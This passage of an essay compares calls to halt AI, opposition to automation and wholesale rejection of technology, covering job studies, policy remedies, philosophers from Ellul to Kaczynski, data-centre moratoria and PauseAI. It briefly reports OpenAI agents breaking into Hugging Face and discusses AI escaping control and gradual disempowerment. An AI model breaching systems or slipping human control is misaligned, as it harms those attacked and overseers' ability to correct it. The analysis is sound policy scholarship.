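Other studies find the same slowdown in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there were taking longer to find new jobs, not because they were losing jobs faster. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, although firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people overall as other firms. But *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found that less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the fall in the US job-finding rate since mid-2023, so AI can't fully explain the difficult job market.

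Two studies found little or no effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish government records of pay and hours. The first version covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Most employers had adopted chatbots and workers reported that they helped, but after two years Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out any average effect on earnings or hours above 2 per cent. A revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* says this also held for heavy users and early-career jobs. This is the most precise evidence against large effects, but the data run only to about the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone.

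The more recent study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the US government's monthly household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result.

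This doesn't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is worse off but still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with the previous four summers could also miss a slow decline that began earlier. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* called claims of harm to particular groups premature. The hiring slowdown has now turned up in several data sets, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

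### Remedies and what they need

If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the usual protections won't help the people it affects. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill that would make large companies report layoffs due to AI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*. Those reports wouldn't include jobs that companies never advertised. Tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, which Amodei supports, wouldn't cover those jobs either.

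Bargaining rights let workers negotiate over how employers use machines, which the Luddites could not legally do. Hobsbawm found that by the late nineteenth century, unions had largely stopped trying to keep machines out and instead tried to secure the jobs of running them at union pay. Similarly, Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. New York has barred its state agencies from using AI in ways that displace workers or affect existing collective agreements. As a remedy, bargaining requires a union with enough members to stop production and a law that lets it bargain over technology. It helps newcomers only if the union also bargains for staffing levels or entry-level posts.

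Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody has to take a worse-paid job. If it covers half and a worker's pay drops from 100 to 80, the worker receives 10. The United States used to run a scheme like this for older workers who lost jobs to imports, with payments for up to two years. Because wage insurance is based on a previous wage, a graduate looking for a first job gets nothing. It also can't encourage people to take new work if no jobs are available.

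Income support would also reach people who never find a job. Amodei suggests a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now collects. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI systems might have no profits to tax. Amodei also thinks that finding purpose without work matters more in the end than the money, and that policy can mostly just give people time to find it.

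A tax on automation makes employers slower to replace people. Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because governments can let firms produce as efficiently as possible and then redistribute income. That advice assumes governments can direct the money to those who lost out, which an ordinary income tax does only roughly. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled workers who choose a type of job when young and can't easily switch later. They found that a government should tax robots only until the workers stuck in routine jobs retire, because younger people can choose other jobs.

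Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), estimated that the best tax would be between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. At the top rate, the machine that costs 95 would cost about 98.5, still less than the 100 in wages, so the employer would still buy it. Only a tax above 5.3 per cent would save those jobs. A tax that small would stop only the machines that cost slightly less than the workers they replace. Lawmakers would also have to define what to tax. Industrial robots are fairly easy to count, but the same AI subscription might help one employee and replace another.

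### The case against slowing automation

Most economists object that slowing automation reduces output and that the loss compounds. If an economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2, it produces about 14 per cent less after thirty years, and the loss also falls on people who never worked in the protected trades. Caprettini and Voth drew a similar lesson from the Swing riots, and suggested in a post for the LSE that societies consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of holding back new technology.

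Opponents of automation can reply that the gain depends on what happens to the workers. If a machine costing 95 replaces workers who cost 100, society is 5 better off if those workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere. If their next jobs pay 75, they lose 25 so that somebody else can save 5. A loss of that size is realistic for some people. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, found that long-serving employees who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25 per cent less several years later. These workers had more to lose than most, and many lived in depressed industrial areas, so the average worker would probably lose less.

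A better machine does raise the total. If it costs 60, it saves 40, so its owners could pay the workers the 25 they lost and keep 15. Economists count that as a gain even if nobody compensates the workers, who are better off only if they are paid. Amodei, whose company sells AI, would accept some inefficiency to slow job losses and expects the gains from AI to cover the cost.

Workers who doubt that compensation will last have a reason to bargain over the machines instead. Hobsbawm found that the farm labourers who rioted in 1830 won higher wages and soon lost them, but threshing machines did not return on anything like their old scale. He couldn't tell how much of this was due to the riots, because many farmers also disliked the machines, and some had put them out in the open for the crowd to smash.

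## What do opponents of technology in general object to?

Opponents of technology in general object to the kind of life people lead in a society organised around machines. Making AI safe wouldn't satisfy them, and neither would compensating everyone who lost a job to it. They differ from the Luddites, most of whom wanted better terms from their employers. Some of the best-known arguments for this view, called technological pessimism, date from the 1950s, when few people had seen a computer.

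### Efficiency as the only measure

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that modern people had lost the power to turn down an efficient method. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) called his subject "technique", which covers far more than machines. *The Technological System*, a chapter of Elwell's 2026 book on Ellul, defines it as all the methods and procedures for getting maximum efficiency in any field. Examples include surgery, propaganda, economic planning, sports training, and office routines in which managers solve every likely problem in advance so that nobody has to rely on ingenuity.

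Ellul accepted that every civilisation had techniques, but thought tradition used to hold them in check, because craftsmen inherited their methods and changed them slowly. Now, he wrote, technique "has become autonomous" and has created a world "which obeys its own laws". He argued that new methods grow out of earlier ones, and that once someone has measured which of two methods works better, people have no real choice between them. When a method causes trouble, people respond with more technique, which Ellul compared to "digging a new hole to fill up an old one".

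Ordinary competition could produce much of what Ellul described, though he wrote about technique almost as if it had a will. Suppose most dairy farmers in a district buy milking robots that cut their costs by a tenth, and the price of milk falls. A farmer who prefers the old way must then buy a robot too or sell the herd, so the old way disappears without anyone deciding that it should.

But if competition is the cause, rules can relieve the pressure, and people sometimes refuse the efficient method. Sports bodies ban performance-enhancing drugs, and nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, even though a market might shorten the waiting lists. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg goes further in *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology* and calls the autonomy of technology an illusion. He argues that culture shapes the design of every device, though people tend to notice this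 only when a device reaches another culture, as when a computer with a Roman keyboard arrives in China or Japan. If designers build their culture's assumptions into machines, other people can ask for machines designed differently.

### The world as a stock of resources

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger was more interested in how people who live with machines see things than in what the machines do. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he contrasts an old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant's engineers see the river as a source of water pressure, and even a tourist who comes for the scenery sees something that the holiday industry keeps on offer. Heidegger called things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock always ready for further use, and he called the outlook that makes everything appear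 as stock "enframing".

Heidegger thought that people become stock as well. His examples were the phrase "human resources" and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now works to supply pulp for newspapers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds that many people now treat even a holiday as a way to "recharge our batteries" for more work.

Heidegger thought this outlook was more dangerous than any lethal machine, because people might lose the ability to see the world differently without noticing. But he also wrote that there is "no demonry of technology", and that human action alone could never remove the danger. He put some hope in reflection and in art. In a later speech, included in *Discourse On Thinking*, he called it "foolish to attack technology blindly" and advised people to use their devices while staying free enough to let go of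 them. No law could bring about this attitude, and he didn't ask for one. In *Heidegger on Technology’s Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, Thomson also finds both promise and danger in Heidegger's account.

Heidegger overstated the contrast between old and modern technology. Medieval millers dammed streams and stored the water in ponds until they needed it, and slave owners treated people as stock thousands of years before modern technology existed. His account is also little help with particular decisions. He notes that uranium can provide energy "either for destruction or for peaceful use", but on his view people treat nature as a store of energy whether they build a bomb or a reactor, so a government would need some other reason to choose between them.

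### Kaczynski's case against reform

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed his essay, and The Washington Post published it in September 1995 on the advice of the US attorney general and the director of the FBI. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. The murders were indefensible, but they don't settle whether the essay's argument is sound.

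*Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which Kaczynski wrote under the name FC, starts from the claim that people need goals that take effort, that they need to reach some of them, and that most need to do so under their own direction. Kaczynski argues that industrial society leaves little room for this because production depends on coordinating huge numbers of people. If a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it, so most people have to adjust to decisions made by someone far away.

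Kaczynski then argued that reform can't fix this. Technologies depend on one another, so people can't keep modern medicine without the chemistry, computing and wealth behind it. New devices also stop being optional. Nobody had to buy a car at first, but cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work or the shops, and even pedestrians had to wait at traffic lights. Finally, he thought that inventions outlast laws. He compared freedom to a weak landowner whose powerful neighbour repeatedly demands land and settles for half of what he asked for, until the neighbour owns all of it.

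He therefore wanted a revolution to destroy the industrial system everywhere. He admitted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself, but said that freedom and dignity mattered more to him than a long life.

In a passage on intelligent machines, Kaczynski thought people would hand over one decision after another because the machines made better ones, until society became too complicated for humans to run. Turning the machines off at that point "would amount to suicide". He did not expect the machines to seize power. Someone can accept this argument without a theory about what AI systems want, even if they reject the rest of the essay.

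### Kingsnorth and "the Machine"

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist who converted to Orthodox Christianity, brought this tradition up to the present in *Against the Machine* (2025). According to Penguin's summary of the book, he traces a single process from the Industrial Revolution to AI, in which people damage the Earth and become less human themselves. Kingsnorth calls this process "the Machine", and Wayfare's *Choosing God or the Machine* connects it with Ellul's concept of technique. Tyson's *Book Review* also places Kingsnorth in Ellul's tradition.

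Kingsnorth doesn't think better leaders would help. In a passage quoted in *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025), he wrote that the West's decline is "not a matter of the wrong people being in charge", and that its upheavals have "ultimately spiritual roots". On this view, even a harmless and well-regulated AI system would be one more step in the wrong direction. Reviewers have found other examples. Fazio's *Paul Kingsnorth, “Against the Machine”*, written in 2026 just after Artemis II returned from the moon, starts with the billionaires behind the new space race.

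Kingsnorth recommends ties to land, nature and heritage, attention to spiritual life, and suspicion of entrenched power. Individuals and small communities can act on most of this without waiting for a government, but it is much less clear what a whole country would do. Wainwright, in *Rerouting to Find Meaning*, praises Kingsnorth's book but says it offers no neat answers, and Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) asks whether critics like Kingsnorth have a coherent alternative.

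*The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review in The New Atlantis, calls Kingsnorth's critique of technology "frustratingly broad" but not necessarily wrong. It begins with an Agatha Christie character who fears that someone is slowly poisoning her. Her doctor blames gastritis, but she feels better whenever a certain person is away. A broad complaint can likewise be right even if each symptom has an ordinary explanation. But the woman had a reason to suspect one particular cause, and Kingsnorth's case would be stronger with similar evidence, such as people recovering when they give up a technology and getting worse when they take it up again.

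### Do these arguments condemn medicine?

Around 1800, roughly two in five children died before age five. Today about one in 27 does, largely because of clean water, sewers, vaccines, antibiotics and more food. Anyone who opposes modern technology as a whole has to address this fall in child deaths.

Ellul's argument doesn't require condemning technologies that save lives. He counted surgery as technique without calling it bad, and he objected that efficiency had pushed out every other standard. Heidegger's argument is harder to reconcile with such benefits. He lists the extraction of nitrogen from the air among the ways people make demands on nature, and by common estimates the fertiliser made from that nitrogen feeds nearly half the people alive. He could reply that he was describing a way of seeing, which people might escape while still using fertiliser, but then he would be objecting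 to that way of seeing rather than to technology.

Kaczynski acknowledged in his essay that industry had greatly lengthened lives, and that after the Roman Empire fell, European cities took many centuries to regain their earlier standard of sanitation. He still concluded that industrial society should end, but most people will take that conclusion as a reason to look for a mistake in his premises. He also contradicted himself by objecting to distant strangers deciding other people's fate while proposing that a small group of revolutionaries, without other people's consent, bring about a collapse that would kill a large part of humanity.

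Kaczynski's claim that people must take or leave technology whole is also too strong. Advanced technologies depend on basic ones much more than the other way round. Hospital scanners need power stations, which ran for decades before anyone invented the scanners. People could give up facial recognition or social media and still have sewers. Kaczynski himself distinguished tools that a village craftsman can make, such as water wheels, from systems that need a large organisation, such as aqueducts, and noted that water wheels survived the fall of Rome.

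Amish communities in North America decide about technologies one at a time, which shows that selection is possible. Many refuse to own cars but accept lifts in other people's and go to modern hospitals. They depend on others to run the industrial society that builds those cars and hospitals, as Kaczynski could object, but for generations they have still limited how much technology shapes their daily lives.

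The pessimists have a better reply, that the harm comes from dependence rather than from any single device. Kaczynski conceded that the telephone had "many advantages and no disadvantages". He objected to what happened once people had accepted hundreds of such improvements and could no longer live without them. Someone who refuses to carry a smartphone today may have trouble parking a car or using a bank. Listing useful inventions doesn't answer this objection, because people who come to depend on an invention usually found it useful.

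But people have always depended on things they couldn't control. A medieval peasant depended on the harvest and the landlord, and was hardly freer than someone who relies on a water company. People's freedom seems to depend on whether they can withdraw from a system, or at least have a say in how others run it. Governments and companies can protect both without abolishing the technology. Shops can accept cash, public offices can keep paper forms, and a hospital that uses AI to read scans can employ enough radiologists who still know how to read them. Each of these costs money, so competition will tend to remove them, as Ellul would have predicted. The dependence argument therefore supports paying for such alternatives, but it does little to justify revolution.

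### Jonas and Joy: caution without rejection

The philosopher Hans Jonas asked for restraint without opposing technology as such. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that older ethics dealt mainly with how people treated others close to them in time and place. He thought modern technology lets people acting together damage the whole biosphere, and that their power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results. He concluded that people have a duty to learn as much as they can about the effects of their actions and to admit how much they still don't know.

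Jonas proposed a new moral rule, that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence" of genuine human life. He knew that consistency alone couldn't justify the rule, because a generation that used up everything and left nobody to follow it would not be contradicting itself. The duty to let humanity continue therefore needs a metaphysical basis. Readers who have no such basis can still accept the rule because they care about their descendants.

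Unlike Kaczynski's argument, Jonas's does not object to ordinary medicine. His rule applies to actions whose failure could be permanent and affect everyone. If a new operation fails, it harms a limited number of patients, and surgeons can stop doing it. Of these arguments, Jonas's is the closest to the one for pausing AI.

It is hard to know when to listen to a warning. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them later because things didn't turn out so badly. That defense is fair when the warning worked, but a prophet who was simply wrong could also use it. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years fixing a date error in computers. Little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less to prepare, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

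Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an even less likely critic. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, could endanger the human species. He worried most that their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism could keep spreading after its makers had lost control of it. Small groups might also be able to build one without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require.

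Joy quoted Kaczynski's passage about handing decisions to machines, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy condemned the murders, but he thought the passage deserved an answer. Joy's answer was much narrower than Kaczynski's. Dixon reports in *Manifest Technology* that Joy raised the possibility of researchers voluntarily giving up work in these fields. Joy did not object to the rest of technology, including the computers his company sold.

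Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Though an optimist, he thus agreed with the pessimist Kaczynski that society couldn't simply decline a powerful technology. A more practical problem with Joy's proposal was that his fields were too broad. Engineered bacteria had been making human insulin since the early 1980s, and giving up genetic engineering altogether would have ended that. A ban on releasing dangerous self-copying organisms would have addressed his fear while sacrificing much less.

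### Progress as good in itself

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the opposite view in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, reported that it opens with the words "We are being lied to". The supposed lies are that technology takes jobs, increases inequality and threatens health and the environment. Andreessen denied that he was a utopian, but Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen has money at stake because his firm invests in AI companies.

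His main argument is about economic growth, which he says can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are starting to shrink and resources have limits, so lasting growth has to come from technology. Growth pays for nearly everything else people want, and he believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He concludes that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder".

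Andreessen is right about much of technology's record, as the fall in child deaths shows. He describes technology and markets as a machine that drives itself upward, and Ellul described something similar, but Andreessen welcomes it. Like Kaczynski, he judges all technology together, from vaccines to nerve gas. Even if inventions have done far more good than harm on average, that is little evidence that the next one is safe. He also believes later inventions will repair the damage done by earlier ones, which assumes that the damage leaves people able to invent them. Jonas thought modern technology had made that assumption unsafe.

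## How do the three positions differ, and where do they meet?

People with different positions often support the same law, so you can't always tell from their demands what they object to. It helps more to ask what would have to change before they accepted the technology.

| | Halting AI development | Opposing automation | Opposing technology in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of complaint | AI systems too capable for people to control | Machines that do work people live from | A way of life organised around machines and efficiency |
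| How the harm comes about | A system escapes control, or somebody misuses it, and nobody can undo the damage | Employers replace workers, who lose pay and bargaining power even if the machine works perfectly | People come to depend on technology and can no longer live or think differently |
| Exit condition | Good evidence that developers can control the next models | A share of the gains, protection, or a say in how employers use machines | Often nothing that a better machine could provide |
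| Remedy | A pause, pacing or a ban, preferably in all the leading countries | Union contracts, income support, taxes on automation | Personal restraint and small communities, or for Kaczynski, revolution |
| Attitude to other technologies | Usually favourable | Favourable unless they threaten jobs | Suspicious of most |

The table sorts arguments, and one person can hold several of them. For example, the 2023 open letter raised both job losses and loss of control. Joy criticised new technologies but belongs in the first column, because he wanted restraint only where the damage could be permanent.

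### Three imaginary systems

Suppose a company builds an AI system that follows its owners' instructions, can be switched off at any time, and does most paid work for less than a worker's wage. Someone whose only fear is losing control of AI would have no reason to stop it. Opponents of automation would object unless workers shared the gains. Some would object even then, because workers have no leverage to strike when nobody needs their labor. Opponents of technology would object however generously the gains were shared, because people would depend on the system for nearly everything.

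Suppose a laboratory builds a system that searches for flaws in software. It replaces no workers, but the staff aren't sure they could stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came close to this case. People who want a halt would object to the system. A trade union would have no job losses to oppose, though its members would be in as much danger as anyone else. Ellul would probably have objected too, but because the system is one more technique for repairing the damage done by the last one.

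A program that only looks for tumours in scans is unlikely to escape human control, and most people who want to halt AI development would keep it. Radiologists might object if their hospital planned to employ fewer of them, and drop the objection if it promised not to. Opponents of technology would disagree among themselves. Kaczynski would have given up the program along with the rest of modern medicine, whereas many Amish patients might accept it. If the program is a general frontier model with some medical training added, a halt would leave the current version in use but prevent a better one. Patients could then miss the improvement even though nobody campaigning for the halt objected to medical AI.

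### Who wants to stop data centres?

Governments have already tried a fourth case, a moratorium on new data centres, which house the chips for training and running AI. Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counted more than 100 local moratoria in March. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

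On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. It applies to proposed sites that could draw at least 50 megawatts, about as much power as tens of thousands of homes use. Officials have up to a year to study energy, water, air pollution, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to Randolph's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (2026). Hochul said demand for AI threatened to raise electricity bills, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. By December, a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, with support from environmental advocates and many upstate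 residents, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

City officials gave similar reasons. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Boise, Idaho, cited data centres' demand for electricity, water and land, and their noise, heat and emissions, although no company had applied to build a very large one there. Memphis, which passed a 135-day pause, also cited backup generators, traffic and air quality. Marshalltown, Iowa, also listed wastewater and emergency response, and Edmond, Oklahoma, wanted more time to study land use. None of these reasons concerns losing control of AI or losing jobs to it. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter controls in 46.

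Most of these moratoria therefore don't express any of the three positions, because neighbours who object to noise and higher bills are objecting to a particular building. A remote data centre with its own solar farm and quiet, dry cooling would meet most of the cities' concerns, but a company could still use it to train a dangerous model.

The proposal for a national moratorium is broader. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a separate bill from the one that would ban superintelligence, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on several matters:

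- Federal officials would have to approve AI products as safe before companies released them.
- The government would have to prevent job losses due to AI and share the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change, receive subsidies or go ahead without the consent of the communities affected.

The United States would also stop exporting AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Sanders quotes the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence in support. But Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that his proposal is more scattershot than his talk of AI safety suggests. Unlike New York's order, it makes no exception for medical AI.

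The bill's supporters emphasise different parts of it. Sanders, in *Yes, We Need a Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, complained that people had thought the idea "radical, fringe and Luddite", and cited the loss of tens of millions of jobs as well as the environment. *Congress*, an appeal from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, concentrates on water, energy bills, pollution and local communities. The AAUP, which represents American university professors, wants democratic control of technology and good union jobs. The Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion* makes an argument that applies to any new technology whose consequences people don't fully understand, but it asks only for a pause to evaluate them.

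Even the sponsors' press releases describe the threat from harmful AI products differently. The Senate release lists "the future of humanity" among the things threatened. The release from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), instead lists "long-term economic and social stability", although she speaks of "existential harm" elsewhere in it.

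In November, Democratic members of the House called for the bill to pass. At their press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy costs, the power grid, and air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Some Republicans want a pause too. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

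Combining so many demands could make the moratorium very long, since a law protecting workers wouldn't end it until Congress had also dealt with product safety and the climate. Combining them could also make the moratorium fragile, because Congress can repeal it at any time and supporters whose demands were met early might stop defending it.

So far the local moratoria have barely slowed construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked planned projects one by one and found that only three, totaling 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts of capacity in areas with moratoria, were likely to face a delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That count leaves out a pause in Texas, but the industry expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027 alone. Developers can also go elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium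 on New Data Centers* mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line.

A national moratorium would close that escape route, and over several years it could slow AI a great deal by limiting the supply of compute. But companies could still train new models in existing data centres. A company short of chips might even serve fewer customers so that it could train more, which is the opposite of what a pause is meant to achieve.

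### PauseAI and its coalition

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that lobbies governments and organises protests, denies that its members are simply afraid of new technology. According to its *FAQ*, most of them "consider themselves techno-optimists", and many are gadget lovers or work in AI development. They want to ban only general AI systems more powerful than today's, which would leave almost all existing AI and most future models legal.

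PauseAI offers no survey to support this description of its members, but the description fits its policy. Its conditions for lifting the ban are much stricter than its tone suggests. It would keep the ban until developers know how to build "provably safe" AI and have it under democratic control. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so the ban could last for decades. The requirement for democratic control also goes beyond safety, because it would rule out a perfectly obedient system that served only one company's shareholders. Opponents of automation would dislike that system too.

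Stronger evidence that people can want a slowdown without opposing technology comes from leaders of AI companies, who make their living by automating work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres used to lead the campaign, but by July co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies were increasingly championing it.

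Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, welcomes anyone who wants to pause frontier training, whatever their reason. She and most of the movement's leaders fear extinction most, but her coalition also includes artists worried about copyright and their jobs, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. She also worries that AI systems might become sentient, and thinks a pause would be the only safe course for their sake.

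Critics who share Elmore's fear of extinction think such a coalition will target the wrong systems. Its members might spend their energy on image generators, which have little to do with extinction. They might also win rules that burden small developers and leave a few giant companies in control of frontier AI. Elmore sees no conflict between her allies' concerns. She thinks all of them would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful models before anyone understood what they were doing, so they don't have to agree on which harm is worst.

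She is right about harms that grow as models become more capable, but her answer works less well for harms that existing models already cause. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator gains little from a pause that leaves the generator in use, and has good reason to campaign against the generator instead.

The allies also disagree about facts. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of AI dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype, while some safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use, a claim the article supports. Local activists may also lose interest once they have stopped their local project. These groups can still march for the same pause, but they will probably disagree about when to end it.

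### Would halting AI mean halting technology?

Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and are making one exception. Some opponents reply that this exception will soon cover almost everything, because if AI systems take over the work of scientists and engineers, they will produce most inventions and most economic growth. On this argument, pausing AI now is like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later progress would depend on it.

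The size of the exception depends on how much AI contributes. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year and improvements in AI account for half a percentage point, ending those improvements would remove a quarter of its growth. If AI later raised growth to 20 per cent and accounted for 18 points of it, the same decision would remove nine-tenths.

A pause on frontier models wouldn't cost much at first, because businesses would still be finding uses for the models they had. One defender of this view expects growth to exceed 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027, mainly because engineers would build the existing systems into robots. Others doubt this. Training robots takes a lot of compute, partly because developers generate much of the practice data in simulations, so a limit on chips would slow robotics as well. Neither side has much evidence, since no economy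 has yet been in this situation.

This argument is about what a pause would give up, and it doesn't change what supporters of a pause object to. If a regulator grounds the only type of aircraft an airline owns, the airline stops flying, but the regulator hasn't turned against aviation and will lift the order once engineers fix the fault. The comparison holds only if somebody can say what would count as a fix for AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed, has no such condition. If AI became the source of most progress, the practical effects of that ban would be much closer to those of opposing technology in general, even if its supporters supported every other technology.

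In a more radical version of the argument, even AI's dangers are not exceptional. Farming destroyed the hunter-gatherers' world, often violently, yet worthwhile lives continued. Such lives might also continue in digital form if AI systems outnumbered or replaced humans. People who want a halt can accept the history and still reject the conclusion, because they care whether humans survive. This disagreement is about values and has little to do with whether someone likes technology.

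### Losing control by losing work

The distinction between losing jobs and losing control is harder to defend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over society because machines had replaced their labour. They say this could happen even if AI improved steadily and no system turned against its owner.

Their argument starts with why governments and markets serve people. People influence them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and payments for labour about 60 per cent, so companies need people as customers and as workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator has to keep the police and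 soldiers reasonably content.

If AI systems did all this work, institutions would no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence over them would weaken too. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, but then AI replaces most workers and the government taxes a few AI companies instead. Schools used to pay for themselves by producing taxpayers, but now they are only an expense. Ministers have less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies. If voters protest, the government can break up the crowd with automated police instead of human officers who might hesitate. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

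Nobody has to plan such an outcome. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that lets AI make them faster, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Companies that grow rich this way can then spend money to change laws and public opinion in their favour. The economy might look healthy throughout. In the milder version, people stay well off but decide less and less. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

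Earlier machines didn't have this effect, because they took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work. The new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model wouldn't help people if AI did those better too.

On this account, people lose control when AI takes most jobs, even if the AI is obedient. Generous payments wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people living on money from the state would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A basic income might therefore satisfy someone who objected to automation because of lost pay, but it wouldn't remove the danger of disempowerment.

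The argument also reveals a gap in the usual proposals for a pause, because they leave existing models in use and it is the use of AI that would disempower people. During a pause, employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, though probably fewer than if the models kept improving. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies closer to those of people who oppose automation. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for keeping people involved in important industries. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try to evade them and countries that gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

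Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. The account's feedback loops all make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. People who fear losing their livelihoods could likewise resist AI long before most of them had lost anything, and their resistance might change AI's course.

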